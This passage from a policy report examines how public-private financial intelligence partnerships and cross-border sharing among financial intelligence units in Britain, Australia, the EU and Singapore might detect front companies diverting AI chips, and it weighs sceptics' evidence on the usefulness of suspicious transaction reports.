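The NECC also describes how one of the Amber alerts came about. Criminals were adding stolen card details to payment apps on phones, which let them get past many of the banks' usual fraud checks. The NECC learned of this through talks with companies at the new Online Crime Centre, which shares data between sectors and is focusing at first on fraud and high-volume cybercrime. A specialist on loan from Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, led the drafting, with contributions from trade associations and regulators. The alert explains the criminals' methods so that banks can detect them. An alert on AI hardware would need a similar arrangement, perhaps led by an export-control officer, since few bankers know which servers need a licence or what a plausible buyer looks like.

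### What JMLIT reported for 2025/26

According to the NECC, JMLIT led directly or indirectly to 105 arrests in 2025/26 and to the identification of 1,638 new accounts associated with crime and 326 new suspects. It also helped the authorities to identify, restrain, seize or file for civil recovery of £47.2 million. Sceptics doubt how much such totals prove, and the £47.2 million combines money that the authorities only identified with money that they took.

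The 2025/26 figures suggest that the partnership is becoming more active. In its first ten years, the NCA's partnership team supported more than 1,200 operations, identified over 10,000 criminal accounts, and provided intelligence that led directly to 419 arrests and to the seizure or restraint of more than £250 million. That is an average of about 1,000 accounts, 42 arrests and £25 million a year, and the 2025/26 figures are well above all three. However, the 2025/26 figures include indirect results, which the ten-year arrest figure leaves out, so the real increase is probably smaller.

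One British case outside banking closely resembles the diversion of AI hardware. Among goods seized on the Thai border was a box of UK SIM cards, apparently on its way to scam compounds in South East Asia. With help from its Ofcom specialist and the Royal Thai Police, the NECC compared the serial numbers with British suppliers' records. Phone companies then shared the numbers with Stop Scams UK, a membership body for telecoms, financial and technology firms, so that other members could find fraudulent accounts opened with them. AI chips also have serial numbers, and a manufacturer's records could identify the first buyer in the same way. But the SIM investigation began only after the cards had been seized, so while it shows that companies will help to trace a known shipment, it is little evidence that they would notice one in time.

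### Data Fusion

JMLIT's banks each search their own records for names in a particular case. In July 2024 the NCA and a group of banks started a pilot called Data Fusion, which combines data from several banks. Law enforcement officers, bank investigators and data scientists formed a Joint Analytical Team to analyse the account and transaction data. The pilot produced more than 300 intelligence products for British law enforcement.

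One of them concerned an organised crime group from the Western Balkans suspected of laundering cash internationally. The joint team identified the suspects, and police arrested four people. The intelligence was detailed enough for investigators to propose a separate charge of mortgage fraud to the Crown Prosecution Service. When the NCA described the case in July 2025, two of the four were on bail and the other two remained under investigation. The case is evidence of faster leads, but it had not yet led to convictions.

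Data Fusion became permanent in July 2025. It combines data from eight major UK banks, five of which (Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest, Nationwide and Santander UK) have lent staff to the joint team. The NECC reports that since July 2025 the team has sent more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence to the NCA and other law enforcement bodies, which led the NCA to start more than 50 pieces of intelligence work. The team has also sent more than 50 pieces of financial intelligence to banks so they could review and tighten their controls. The total for law enforcement is lower than the pilot's, though the NCA may count a "product" differently from a "dissemination".

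The NECC plans to turn the project into a full financial intelligence service by 2027–28. It wants to add more data, use machine learning and large language models, and set up similar arrangements in other industries that move or store money. It also wants banks to spend less effort on compliance work that is of little use to investigators.

Pooled data could help in the hypothetical purchase if the buyer had split the money among several companies in B. Suppose four new companies, each using a different bank, receive $50 million apiece from the same sender in A and pay the same reseller in C. Each bank sees one new customer with one large order, but an analyst with all four sets of records could see a single purchase of $200 million. A buyer who knows which eight banks take part can easily avoid this by using a bank outside the group.

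### Fintel Alliance

AUSTRAC launched Fintel Alliance in 2017. It is much smaller than JMLIT, and firms can join only if AUSTRAC's chief executive invites them. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance*, updated in December 2025, lists 31 members. Seven are banks, and the others include Western Union, PayPal, gambling companies, police forces, the tax office, Britain's NCA and New Zealand's FIU. The members also include the Australian Border Force, which can stop a shipment at the docks, but not the Department of Defence, which licenses controlled exports, or any company that makes or distributes computers.

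Fintel Alliance members lend staff to AUSTRAC's offices in Sydney and Melbourne, where they exchange and analyse financial intelligence together in close to real time. In April 2025, AUSTRAC expanded the partnership, giving it its own branch and more staff. A senior manager on loan from ANZ Bank also began helping to lead efforts to work more closely with industry and government, and other members' staff began attending closer to full time. A new protocol offers three levels of membership. Strategic members take part in governance and projects, operational members join the working groups that interest them, and intelligence members mostly receive information and opt into specific work.

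The legal basis is the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006, which also requires banks to file SMRs. The Act makes unauthorised disclosure of AUSTRAC's information an offence, for secondees as well as AUSTRAC's own staff. A seconded banker who learns about a rival bank's customer therefore can't pass the name to colleagues at their own bank without authorisation. Until March 2025, the Act's tipping-off offence also prevented a bank from telling almost anyone outside government that it had filed an SMR. The offence now covers only disclosures that could prejudice an investigation, which should make it easier for banks to share information with each other.

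Three working groups do much of the Fintel Alliance's regular work. One brings together cryptocurrency exchanges, police and officials, and another includes every Australian casino. The third covers national security, and in 2024–25 it worked on financial indicators and data tools for spotting threats. An Australian effort on compute diversion would probably fit best in this third group, which already combines bank records with the work of police and security officials.

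The working groups also help write threat alerts. AUSTRAC's *2024–25 Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract* (2025) describes two. Casinos were worried about customers from countries that sell residency or citizenship to investors, so their working group studied how criminals might use such schemes to hide their identities, and sent an alert with warning signs to the other working groups and international partners. The second alert dealt with money-transfer businesses that misuse cryptocurrency exchanges, and went to members of the alliance and its virtual assets group. AUSTRAC also publishes financial crime guides that any business can read.

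AUSTRAC reports that the Fintel Alliance had 30 members, two alerts and three closed projects in 2024–25. Unlike the NECC, it gives no annual totals for accounts, arrests or seizures, so the two partnerships' results are hard to compare.

### Bank data in one place, by legal notice

Fintel Alliance also pools data through its Collaborative Analytics Hub. In the first project, AUSTRAC issued legal notices requiring participating banks to provide records of cash deposits made at counters and cash machines. Data scientists from the banks helped AUSTRAC design the analysis, and they held workshops to limit the request to the data fields it needed. The combined records showed suspicious deposits that had not been visible before, and AUSTRAC says the criminal networks behind them now face law enforcement action.

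Under JMLIT, section 7 allows a bank to help the NCA, but the Australian legal notice obliges a bank to provide the records. A bank that fears complaints from customers might prefer the notice, because it can say it had no choice.

AUSTRAC calls the Fintel Alliance's analytics hub "limited in scale, automation, and architectural maturity" in a procurement notice quoted in iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub*. The hub has so far worked one project at a time, so AUSTRAC plans to replace it with a platform for near real-time exchange.

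Cash deposits made a good first subject because every bank can identify them. A project on AI hardware would first have to identify payments for computers. A bank usually knows what business its own customer is in, but the front company's bank in B may know little more about the reseller in C than its name. So the hub would need a list of resellers from manufacturers and distributors. Fintel Alliance has no manufacturers or distributors as members at present, though it has added new kinds of firm before.

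### A closed project on environmental crime

Of the three projects that Fintel Alliance closed in 2024–25, the one on environmental crime is the most useful comparison. In 2021 FATF urged countries to pay more attention to the money behind environmental crime, and AUSTRAC's members began the project in 2022. Banks and agencies compared trends, warning signs and ways of detecting them. The banks then looked for customers whose payments matched the warning signs. They sent AUSTRAC reports on these customers or took the matter as far as enforcement action, and AUSTRAC could pass suitable reports to state and federal environment agencies. When the project ended in 2024, AUSTRAC said that banks were filing more and better reports about such crimes.

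AUSTRAC does not say how many more, or whether anybody went to prison. But illegal timber exports are similar to diverted shipments of servers, because people trade the same goods legally every day and a bank can't treat the payment itself as a sign of crime. Before the project, banks also had no established way to pass their suspicions to the agency that understood the goods, and AUSTRAC lists creating one among the results. For AI hardware, the equivalent would be a way to pass suspicions to the export-control agency.

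The timing supports the view that partnerships are faster. Australian banks had the warning signs by 2024, two years before the heads of the Egmont Group's FIUs endorsed their bulletins on environmental crime. But the bulletins are for FIUs around the world, while Fintel Alliance was mainly briefing Australian firms.

### How long a briefing takes

Partnerships can work very quickly if the authorities already know what they are looking for. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance identifies buyers of Australian produced child exploitation material* describes an operation in which analysts from eight banks spent three days examining payments with AUSTRAC specialists and referred ten suspected buyers to law enforcement. In Britain's Operation Atlantic, the NECC worked with the US Secret Service, Canadian authorities and cryptocurrency firms to trace stolen money as it moved. They identified 20,000 victims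 and froze more than $12 million.

In Western Australia, police and Fintel Alliance investigated "cuckoo smurfing", in which launderers pay criminal cash into the accounts of people expecting a legitimate transfer from abroad. One syndicate tried to move A$5.4 million in six weeks through 1,879 cash deposits into 167 accounts. On one day it made 87 deposits at cash machines in Perth. Because the analysts understood the method, they could predict where the next deposits were likely, and police could be ready to respond. Police arrested five people, and the intelligence led to further arrests and the seizure of another A$4 million.

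A partnership takes much longer when it must first learn the pattern. In February 2022, Fintel Alliance started a project on criminals who recruit international students as money mules to move criminal money through their own accounts. The web address of AUSTRAC's public guide on the subject is dated June 2024, which suggests the guide was published about 28 months after the work began. Members had probably shared some of the warning signs among themselves before then.

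Australia's investigation into mortgage fraud, Operation Claw, falls between these cases. In August 2025, news emerged of a syndicate that had allegedly obtained about A$150 million in fraudulent loans from National Australia Bank. A briefing by Australia's Treasury (2026) suggests that this prompted Commonwealth Bank to look harder at its own loans. By late February 2026, Commonwealth Bank had identified around A$1 billion in suspect home loans and told police and regulators. It shared its findings through Fintel Alliance, which tested them with nine other large lenders. According to The Adviser's *AUSTRAC urges tougher checks as mortgage fraud probe widens*, at least ten lenders began sharing loan data with AUSTRAC in March.

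The combined data showed the same warning signs at all the large banks, including the same mortgage brokers, accountants and law firms appearing repeatedly in suspect applications. "Each bank may see only one fragment," Thomas said in AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*. AUSTRAC put the suspected fraud at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars, well below the A$4 billion or more that the press has reported for the five largest banks. It found no evidence of widespread money laundering.

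The Adviser reported in August 2026 (*AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe*) that AUSTRAC had received about 1,800 suspicious matter reports after sending a threat alert to more than 100 lenders and industry associations. By then AUSTRAC had also issued an updated alert and referred around 200 brokers, lawyers, accountants and companies to police, tax agencies and the corporate regulator. The operation began in February, so both alerts came out within about six months, and the first must have come considerably earlier because lenders had time to respond to it.

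The 1,800 reports are probably the best evidence for this view, since banks and other lenders could have filed them earlier and mostly hadn't. Newspapers had covered the scandal since February, so lenders would probably have filed some of the reports without the alert. This only partly weakens the evidence, because lenders also learned what to look for from the press coverage, as Commonwealth Bank seems to have done from the news about another bank.

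Operation Claw also showed the limits of briefings, because lenders couldn't easily tell a forged payslip from a real one. In April their associations asked the government for access to tax records and company registers so they could check applicants' claims. Bankers looking for diverted servers would have a similar problem. An alert can tell them to ask for the end-user statement or the export licence, but a competent forger will still get past them unless the export-control agency will confirm that a licence is real.

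### How the two partnerships differ

| | JMLIT and Data Fusion | Fintel Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see names | Vetted bank staff in the operations group, and the joint team at the NCA | Members' staff working on a case with AUSTRAC, under its secrecy rules |
| Who starts a case | Usually an investigator with names to check | An investigator, AUSTRAC or a member firm |
| Who writes a typology | An expert group, or a specialist who consults the industry | A working group or project team of officials and firms |
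| How it reaches firms | A Red or Amber alert | A threat alert to members or a whole industry, or a public guide |
| What firms do with it | Check customers, change their controls, file SARs | Check customers, change their controls, file SMRs |

Government officials in Australia can also search AUSTRAC's records without going through the alliance. AUSTRAC (2026) counted 10 million searches by 5,331 users in 41 partner agencies. A customs officer or police analyst at one of these agencies may therefore find an SMR about a front company without knowing about Fintel Alliance.

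Of these differences, who starts a case matters most for chips, because a diverted order has no victim to report it. In Operation Claw, the bank noticed something wrong in its own books and told the other partners. A distributor with doubts about a reseller could do the same if it belonged to the partnership. JMLIT already includes technology companies, so admitting a server distributor would not be a big change.

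### AI hardware and the official priorities

The NECC and AUSTRAC name no alerts about AI hardware in their latest annual reports on these partnerships. The NECC names the three Red alerts and one on digital wallets, and AUSTRAC names alerts on investment visas and on cryptocurrency exchanges. This is weak evidence that no AI hardware alert exists, because the NECC does not name the other nine alerts it issued in 2025/26, and some alerts may go only to members.

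AUSTRAC has written about AI in connection with weapons proliferation, but as a tool for criminals. According to Finance Magnates' *AUSTRAC Names AI and Crypto as New Laundering Layers*, the agency describes sanctioned states using AI to run networks of shell companies, invent businesses, forge trade documents and plan how to evade sanctions. If AI makes front companies cheaper to set up and their paperwork more convincing, banks will also have more trouble spotting the ones that buy chips.

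Export-control evasion isn't among the UK's official priorities either. In July 2025 the NECC, with the agreement of the Financial Conduct Authority, the Home Office and the Treasury, published nine priorities to help banks decide where to put their efforts. They are professional enablers, politically exposed persons, cryptoassets, criminal cash, money laundering linked to priority countries, fraud by international offenders in such countries, money mules, fraud that starts on telecoms services or online platforms, and terrorist financing. An investigation into a chip purchase might still fit under professional enablers if, say, a lawyer had set up the front company.

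The omission could matter because the policy is meant to be cost-neutral. A bank that moves staff to the nine priorities has to take them from other work, and the list does not require it to keep anyone on export controls. But the NECC has issued Red alerts on sanctions evasion, which the list doesn't name either. It could issue them on AI hardware without waiting for the list to change, provided that someone in government asked for them and could supply enough cases to base them on.

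Even a good alert would first reach the firms that one country's authorities know and supervise. If B's banks had learned to recognize a front company for servers, the buyer could register the next one in a country whose banks had not. Authorities can share a list of warning signs abroad without revealing anything about a customer, and AUSTRAC did send its alert on investment visas to foreign partners. The names and payments that would show where the buyer had gone are much harder to share.

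## The case for linking national systems across borders

Suppose the distributor in D reports its doubts about the reseller in C, and D's FIU opens a file on the reseller. In the same week, the bank in B reports the front company and names the reseller as the firm about to receive $200 million. Both FIUs now have the reseller on file because of the same order. They will probably never find out, because no payment runs between B and D and neither FIU has a reason to write to the other.

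Reformers think authorities will keep missing cases like this while FIUs exchange information one request at a time. An FIU can send a request only once it knows whom to ask, and a national partnership such as JMLIT or Fintel Alliance mostly sees what banks in its own country see. Reformers want FIUs, and banks where the law allows it, to routinely compare their data and send a request when they find a match.

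The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, an alliance of authorities, banks, technology firms and charities, discussed the problem at its summit in Vilnius in October 2026. According to its paper *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), financial intelligence units "receive reports they cannot match across borders", and banks withhold information the law often lets them share. The paper summarises discussions among about 170 participants, so it is good evidence of what frustrates practitioners but gives little indication of how many cases they miss.

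### Eighty-four partnerships, mostly national

FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) gives the best picture of existing public-private partnerships, the starting point for linking national systems. It draws on a September 2025 survey of members of FATF and its regional sister bodies, supplemented by public sources. FATF counted at least 84 partnerships. Of the respondents, 52 had at least one domestic partnership and 18 had more than one.

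Partnerships share general patterns more often than operational material, such as case intelligence and customer records. Typologies and risk trends are each shared in 76.9 per cent of the responding jurisdictions, and lists of warning signs in 75.6 per cent. The figures for operational material are between 55 and 65 per cent. These percentages probably overstate how common such sharing is worldwide. FATF received 78 responses covering 55 jurisdictions, and 76.9 per cent corresponds to 60 out of 78, so some countries may count more than once. Countries with partnerships may also have been more likely to reply.

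Sharing between countries is at an earlier stage. FATF found steady progress in exchanging patterns across borders but uneven progress in exchanging names and cases. About half of the partnerships can share information outside their membership, usually with restrictions. Around 41 per cent of responding countries said the available legal gateways affect how much detail they can share.

JMLIT, a national partnership, has some reach across borders within those limits. A participating bank may not pass JMLIT information to outside firms, but it may use it throughout its own worldwide group. JMLIT could therefore reach the front company if it banked in B with a branch of a participating British bank, but probably not otherwise. JMLIT's operations group has also sent selected requests to Fintel Alliance and answered some from the United States, though FATF does not say how many.

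### What the FIUs agreed in Baku

The Egmont Group took up the problem at its annual meeting and, in a public statement of 9 July 2026, agreed to act, "where possible", as a link between national partnerships (Egmont Group, 2026). A partnership in B would give its findings to B's FIU rather than directly to a partnership in C. B's FIU would send them over the group's secure channels to C's FIU, which could then brief its own banks. This requires no new treaty or network, and each FIU controls what leaves its country.

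The group also promised to move from occasional exchanges to more structured ones, and it prefers several partnerships on particular shared risks to one worldwide partnership. It wants joint work first on environmental crime, fraud, virtual assets, trade-based money laundering and corruption. The list includes neither compute diversion nor the financing of weapons proliferation, the closest topic in FATF's standards. Trade-based money laundering, the movement of criminal money through false invoices or shipments, overlaps only partly with compute diversion, since the buyer in A may want real servers and pay the real price. But the list is explicitly open-ended, and a partnership on AI hardware could start with the few countries where companies make and resell most of the chips.

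The statement sets no deadlines and does not require FIUs to act. Its practical follow-up so far is a project led by the FIUs of Canada, El Salvador and Bermuda to write guidance on designing partnerships. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* (2026) reports that the group's next multi-year plan could make systematic exchange mandatory.

### How two units can find a shared name

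Cryptography could let FIUs routinely compare their files without showing them to each other. The simplest version replaces each name with a code that anyone can calculate from the name but nobody can turn back into it. Two units can then exchange codes and see which ones match. Mexican banks exchange warnings about customers on a platform that works roughly like this, with a central computer that passes codes between banks and never receives a name.

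Exchanging lists of coded names gives companies weak protection, because their names are in public registers. A unit could calculate the code for every registered company and check the results against the other unit's list. A better method gives each unit a secret number to encrypt the names.

In a toy version, B has the front company and the reseller on its list, and D has the reseller and a freight forwarder. Both units convert names to numbers by the same public rule, which makes the front company 5, the reseller 12 and the forwarder 20. B's secret number is 3 and D's is 7. To lock a number, a unit raises it to the power of its secret number, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder.

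| Entry | Starting number | After the owner's lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company (B's list) | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Reseller (B's list) | 12 | 11 | **29** |
| Reseller (D's list) | 12 | 38 | **29** |
| Freight forwarder (D's list) | 20 | 33 | 82 |

B sends D the numbers 24 and 11. D adds its own lock and returns 16 and 29 in the same order. D also sends 38 and 33, and B adds its lock to get 29 and 82. The number 29 appears in both results, so B knows that its second entry, the reseller, is also on D's list. The method works because the order of the locks doesn't matter. Raising 12 to the power of 3 and then 7 gives the same result as 7 and then 3. Cryptographers call this private set intersection.

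B learns that D has two entries and that one of them is the reseller. It can't identify the other, and it can't test a guess because it doesn't have D's secret number. Somebody could break the locks by trying every possibility with numbers as small as these, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent. B can now send D an ordinary request over the Secure Web, and the match gives it the reason the Egmont Group's rules require.

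The arithmetic can't correct bad records. If B writes "Limited" and D writes "Ltd", their numbers will differ and the match will fail. Units therefore need to standardize names first or use company registration numbers, which are harder to get wrong but often missing from payment messages.

### FIU.net and the Egmont Group's own system

FIU.net, the network of the European Union's FIUs, already lets units match names. In its original method, a unit converts its list of names into a block of codes, called a filter, and sends it to a partner of its choice. The partner checks its own names against the filter. The codes are deliberately imprecise, so a hit means only that the sender probably has the same name on its list.

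The imprecision protects people on the list but takes up analysts' time. If there are a million possible codes and each unit has 10,000 names, any one name has about a 1 per cent chance of matching by accident, so comparing the two lists would produce about 100 false hits. Fewer possible codes would hide the names better but produce more false hits.

According to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025), the EU's FIUs and the police agency Europol began using a new version of FIU.net on 3 February 2025. The European Commission said it would let them exchange and cross-match information more quickly. PwC Legal reports that AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, is due to take over the network by 2027.

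The Egmont Group wants something similar for its much larger membership. Its *Request for Proposals*, with bids due by November 2024, describes members' exchanges as mostly manual and done by email. It calls for a system that finds matches between two FIUs' subjects without revealing the list of subjects one of them is searching for, but leaves the method to the vendor. Each FIU must convert its data into codes internally, and only the converted data may leave. An FIU can choose whether to join, which data to include and which group of FIUs to match with. FIUs then follow up on matches through the Secure Web.

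These conditions make it easier for a cautious FIU to join. They also mean that D would find the reseller on B's list only if both units had joined, agreed to match with each other and entered the reseller's name. B could easily miss the last step, because its analysts might enter only the front company, which is the subject of the bank's report, and not the firms it paid.

The group hoped to start building in July 2025. Its committee was reviewing pilots and security audits in January 2026, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont WG/RG Meetings, Arusha, Tanzania* (2026).

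### Automatic reports and joint analysis in the European Union

The EU is also trying to stop relying on analysts to decide whether to tell another country. In July 2026 AMLA published draft rules for determining when an STR concerns another member state. FIU.net could apply the criteria automatically and send that state's FIU either the full report or a short set of key data. If B and C were both members, C's FIU might learn about the front company soon after the bank in B reported it, without having to ask. AMLA said that practices now differ between countries, which causes delays and legal uncertainty. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges*.

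AMLA has also finished common templates for all exchanges between the EU's FIUs, along with simpler rules on consent to pass information on. The Commission still has to adopt them. Plenitude Consulting's *AMLA Finalises FIU Cooperation and EPPO Reporting Standards* (2026) expects some of the rules to apply from July 2027 and the more technical ones from July 2028. The later date gives FIUs time to adapt their systems, according to AMLA's *Final Report ITS under Art 31(2) AMLD* (2026). Common templates matter because software can match a company only if it can identify the field that contains the company's name.

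Once matching finds a link, someone has to work out what it means. In a joint analysis, analysts from several FIUs work on the same case, so B, C and D would build one picture of the purchase. AMLA will coordinate such analyses in the EU. Six national FIUs had sent delegates to AMLA by the end of 2025, and AMLP Forum reports that AMLA plans its first exercise by the end of 2026. The Egmont Group approved a project on joint analyses in January 2026. The method suits a large order with several front companies, but it takes analysts' time in every country involved, so FIUs will probably keep it for cases that already look serious.

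### Linking the banks

Some reformers want to connect the banks as well, because an FIU can only match what banks have reported to it. Article 75 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation lets firms covered by the rules form partnerships to share information with each other and with public authorities. It applies from 10 July 2027, according to AMLP Forum. Before a partnership starts, supervisors must check its safeguards in consultation with data-protection authorities, and the partners must assess the risks to the people whose data they will use.

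AMLA and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, are writing guidelines on how to do this. The EDPB plans to consult the public on the draft in the first half of 2027, so banks may not have the final text when the law takes effect. Server distributors probably do not count as covered firms, so the company holding the end-user statement might need another legal basis to take part.

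Britain's experience with domestic sharing suggests that permission alone may change little. A 2017 law lets British banks share suspicions of money laundering with each other, but they used it only six times in 2020 and 2021 and not at all since. A 2023 law has done better. FATF describes a case in which one bank warned another about a customer making large cash deposits. The second bank found a network that had moved more than £10 million. It blocked over £1 million and sent seven warnings to other banks. In a sample of six British institutions, 65 per cent of the investigations that began with shared intelligence led the receiving bank to act.

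The main existing forum for sharing between countries is the Europol Financial Intelligence Public Private Partnership (EFIPPP). Europol created it in 2017, and FATF considers it the first transnational partnership of its kind. It has 98 member institutions from more than 31 countries inside and outside the EU, including 28 FIUs, 17 law-enforcement agencies and 30 financial institutions. Its members build a shared picture of threats, look for legal ways to exchange information and aim to share intelligence on live investigations. JMLIT routinely sends its alerts to EFIPPP, so an alert on AI hardware could reach banks in many countries fairly quickly, even if the names of suspected buyers were not shared abroad.

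FATF says that cross-border partnerships with fixed contact points and agreed reply times, including EFIPPP, have "demonstrably better" turnaround times and results, but it gives no figures with this claim.

Singapore's COSMIC covers only one country, but its design is close to what a search for diverted servers would need. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, built the platform with six major commercial banks. The banks use it to share information about customers whose accounts raise particular concerns, and a Singaporean law protects them when they do. COSMIC focuses on the misuse of companies, trade-based money laundering and proliferation financing. A new company that buys servers for a hidden customer could plausibly count as misuse of a company, and also as proliferation financing if that customer had a weapons programme.

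An earlier Singaporean case shows that comparing trade records can help banks uncover fraud. In 2019 one bank told police about a trading company's false invoices and fake shipments. Other banks then filed their own reports, and it emerged that the company's former chief financial officer had cheated 16 financial institutions out of more than $469 million. A court later sentenced the officer to 20 years in prison. Each lender had a strong motive to help because it had lost money. The banks in the hypothetical purchase lose nothing, so they would have less reason to investigate.

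### Arrests in thirteen jurisdictions

Project FRONTIER+ gives the best evidence that national systems can act together on names and accounts. Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, a police unit that works alongside banks and telecoms firms, started it in October 2024. By the end of 2025 it linked anti-scam agencies, some of which are partnerships with banks, in 13 jurisdictions. The agencies share scam trends, and the alliance gives them a basis for exchanging intelligence in real time and running joint operations.

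Two joint operations in 2025 led to about 2,100 arrests. The agencies froze more than 36,000 bank accounts and seized about S$28.2 million. The operations were far larger than any exchange between FIUs that has won the Egmont Group's award, and they began only about a year after the alliance did. Reformers can fairly say that the obstacles to acting across borders are smaller than they look when governments care about the crime.

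However, the average seizure was less than S$800 per frozen account. The operations froze many small accounts, and victims had often complained about the holders. FRONTIER+ therefore shows that 13 jurisdictions can act on names supplied by victims, but it provides less evidence about chip purchases, which have no victim to complain.

### What exists in late 2026

| Arrangement | Who is or would be linked | Stage |
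|---|---|---|
| FIU.net cross-matching | EU FIUs and Europol | Running |
| EFIPPP | 98 institutions, mainly sharing patterns | Running |
| COSMIC | Six banks in Singapore | Running |
| FRONTIER+ | Anti-scam agencies in 13 jurisdictions | Running |
| Egmont Group matching system | Any member FIU that joins | In pilot |
| JMLIT's operational sharing abroad | Britain with Gibraltar, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man | In pilot |
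| AMLA's first joint analysis | Several EU FIUs | Planned by the end of 2026 |
| Automatic cross-border reports | EU FIUs | Draft rules |
| Article 75 partnerships | Banks, other covered firms and authorities in the EU | Law passed, applies from July 2027 |
| Egmont Group as a link between partnerships | National partnerships, through their FIUs | Agreed, no date |

FIU.net is the only system now in use that compares suspects' names across borders for financial crime in general, and it covers only the EU. If A, B, C and D are spread across several continents, no system now in use would connect them in the way reformers want. The Egmont Group's system, which is still in pilot, could do so because Taiwan and most of the world's trading centres are members of the group. That makes it the most important project on the list for chips.

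### The data-protection objection

An STR records a suspicion, often about somebody who has done nothing wrong and who never learns of the report. Critics of linked systems worry that one bank's mistake could harm a person in other countries. FATF's survey supports part of this concern. Some British banks responded to shared intelligence by closing the customer's account instead of watching it more closely. Singapore's authorities feared that customers flagged on COSMIC would move to banks outside the platform. Closing accounts can also hurt investigations by pushing a suspect to a bank that nobody is watching.

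The rules also differ between countries. One may require its partners to delete a name after a fixed period, while another has no clear policy on deletion. A system that searches for unusual customers can easily end up singling out people of a particular origin or religion.

Supporters answer that private matching reduces the intrusion. In the toy example, D never learns that B suspects the front company, and B never learns the name of the freight forwarder. European law requires sharing to be proportionate, and GCFFC wants regulators to accept such techniques as evidence that it is. According to GCFFC, AMLA's chair, Bruna Szego, told the coalition that fighting financial crime and protecting personal data are complementary priorities.

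This works well for names that don't match but does little for those that do. After a hit, the two FIUs exchange real names and files, so an innocent person whom two banks have wrongly suspected is no better off. Countries also disagree about whether coded data still counts as personal data. A filter that lets its recipient pick out a known person probably counts. FATF adds that these techniques can't replace a legal basis for sharing, and that most partnerships don't use them because of cost, lack of skills, unclear rules and doubts about speed and accuracy.

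Legal limits on what goes into a system may protect people better. France's register of accounts suspected of fraud, which opened in May 2026, contains account numbers but no names, and deletes them after 13 months. In Canada, banks must get the federal privacy commissioner to approve their code of practice before they can share information with each other.

The objection is weaker for chip diversion than for most crimes. European data-protection law covers people, so it applies to the names of a front company's directors and owners but largely not to the name of the company itself. Bank secrecy may still protect the company, but FIUs already exchange records covered by bank secrecy under the Egmont Group's rules.

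The harder choice is which records to match. If financial intelligence units (FIUs) compare only the subjects of their suspicious transaction reports, they intrude on relatively few people but find only companies that both sides already suspect, so they could miss an established reseller that nobody has reported. They could find many more links by also comparing reports on large transactions, which many FIUs collect whether or not anyone is suspicious. But nearly all of the 852 million such reports in 2024 were presumably about honest customers, and a few diverted orders are unlikely to justify a search on that scale.

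## The case that these channels yield too little

Matching FIUs' records across borders helps only if the records are useful, and sceptics think most are not. They argue that banks file millions of reports that nobody uses, and that the authorities recover almost none of the illicit money. Some sceptics have studied money laundering for decades, while others oppose financial surveillance on principle and want to abolish the duty to report. If they are right, a new typology for AI hardware would mostly add to the reports that overloaded analysts don't use.

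### Reports that nobody follows up

Critics often cite Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), which estimated that authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of STRs further. Its data end in 2014, so the figure is dated. At about the same time, the heads of several FIUs estimated in interviews with researchers that 80 to 90 per cent of reports had no immediate value to active investigations. Dolan and Bergin (2025) cite these interviews in *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing*, a review for an anti-corruption research centre. The review also reports that 85 to 95 per cent of the financial crime managers interviewed at private firms disagreed that reporting led to the effective discovery and disruption of crime.

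The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that banks report too much because failing to report a criminal risks a large fine, while a needless report costs very little. Banks therefore file what their staff call "defensive reports" on anything that might look bad later, and the FIU struggles to find the useful reports among the rest.

*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compares Europol's counts of suspicious transaction reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with the average number of laundering convictions over the following three years. On average, there were about 231 reports and one conviction a year per 100,000 people.

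The initial results showed a power-law link between reports and convictions with an exponent below one, meaning that convictions rise more slowly than reports. If the exponent were one half, for example, a country would need four times as many reports to double its convictions.

Differences between countries, such as what their laws count as a report, could produce this pattern by themselves. Jensen and colleagues therefore also compared each country with its own earlier years, and they still found the link. But reports per person grew by almost 240 per cent on average between 2006 and 2014, and convictions also tended to rise, so the two would look connected even if neither affected the other. Once the researchers allowed for this common trend as well as the differences between countries, the remaining link was no longer statistically significant.

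This is fairly good evidence against judging a country by how many reports its banks file, but weaker evidence that the reports are useless. The data have gaps, and if police catch a fraudster through a suspicious transaction report but the conviction is only for fraud, it doesn't count as a laundering conviction. The revised version of March 2026, *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, is more cautious, concluding only that the number of reports is not a reliable indicator by itself.

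FinCEN, the American FIU, reports in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) that banks and other firms filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions that year. The criminal investigation arm of the IRS, the tax authority, traced 11.7 per cent of its new investigations to one of the reports that American law requires. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates from earlier years' caseloads that these reports started about 275 IRS investigations. He compares this with an estimated $59 billion a year in compliance costs.

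Anthony's number needs correcting. By his method, reports of all types started about 308 investigations, of which roughly 275 began with a SAR. His number also covers only one agency, because FinCEN doesn't publish how many FBI investigations began with a report. Still, 275 investigations from 4.8 million SARs is about one for every 17,500.

FinCEN also makes little use of the foreign channel for its own enquiries. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 539 requests to other FIUs, about ten a week across all types of crime. That is one for every 8,900 SARs, whereas the Egmont Group's members together sent about one for every 1,000 reports in 2024. American agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards, and only five had used the Egmont channel. Some of the others may have had no foreign link, but agencies presumably nominated the cases in which financial intelligence had helped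 most. These numbers are discouraging because the United States has the strongest interest in enforcing today's chip controls.

### A tenth of one per cent

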